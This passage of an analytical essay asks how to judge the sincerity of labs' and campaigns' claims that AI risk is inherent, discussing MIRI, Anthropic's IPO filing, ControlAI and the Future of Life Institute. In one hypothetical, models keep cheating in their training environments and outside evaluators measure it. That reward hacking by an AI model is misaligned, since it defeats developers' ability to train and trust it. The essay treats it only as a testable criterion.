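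MIRI was pessimistic about alignment research before it turned mainly to public campaigning. Its current interest in keeping an audience therefore cannot have caused its pessimism, though it could make the pessimism harder to give up.

### Does the speaker bear a cost for it?

A statement is more informative when making it carries a burden that people who don't believe it are less willing to accept. If that burden reduced the developer's false claims of "inherent" from 15 percent back to 5 percent, hearing the developer call a risk inherent would again raise the listener's estimate to 63 percent.

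Accepting a loss is evidence that a label is sincere only if the loss relates to the claim in question. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up business over how customers use its models, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can control the models.

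Slowing down would be more relevant evidence of sincerity. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to outside evaluators but leaving any broader slowdown to the whole industry. In his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that fails. Refusing to slow down unilaterally does not prove insincerity, but it means Anthropic has given up relatively little so far by calling for a slowdown.

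Anthropic's candour with investors could prove expensive later, because someone suing the company might quote the passage about models advancing faster than its ability to safeguard them as evidence that reasonable care was not enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) also reports that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear, an awkward admission for a company selling shares.

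A campaign seldom loses its own supporters by calling a danger inherent, though the label may drive away allies elsewhere. Admitting that a safeguard worked would be riskier, because donors might conclude that the emergency was over. Even a statement that hurts the speaker's interests shows only that the speaker probably believes it, since people have given up careers and fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

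### Does the speaker say what would change it?

A speaker who names evidence that would change the label gives listeners something to check later. The evidence should be specific and observable by someone other than the speaker.

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI does not meet this standard. A better commitment would concern a particular hazard. For example, a developer that calls cheating an operational risk could promise to withdraw the label if, after it repaired the training environments, its next two models still cheated as often as the last one. Outside evaluators could measure how often each model cheated.

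A campaign that calls a risk inherent in present methods could say what would change its mind. It could name a control method and say how many generations of models the method would have to work on while under attack from independent testers. The Future of Life Institute partly does this with its condition of a broad scientific consensus. ControlAI's headline demand for a prohibition has no such condition.

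MIRI could reasonably object that success with weaker models would not show that a method works on a superintelligence. Yampolskiy similarly accepts that nobody can test the safety of systems that do not exist yet, so he calls doubts about them scepticism rather than denial. If only building the system could settle the matter, a speaker who cannot name another test is not necessarily being evasive. But even sincere testimony is then weak evidence, and listeners have to judge the argument for themselves.
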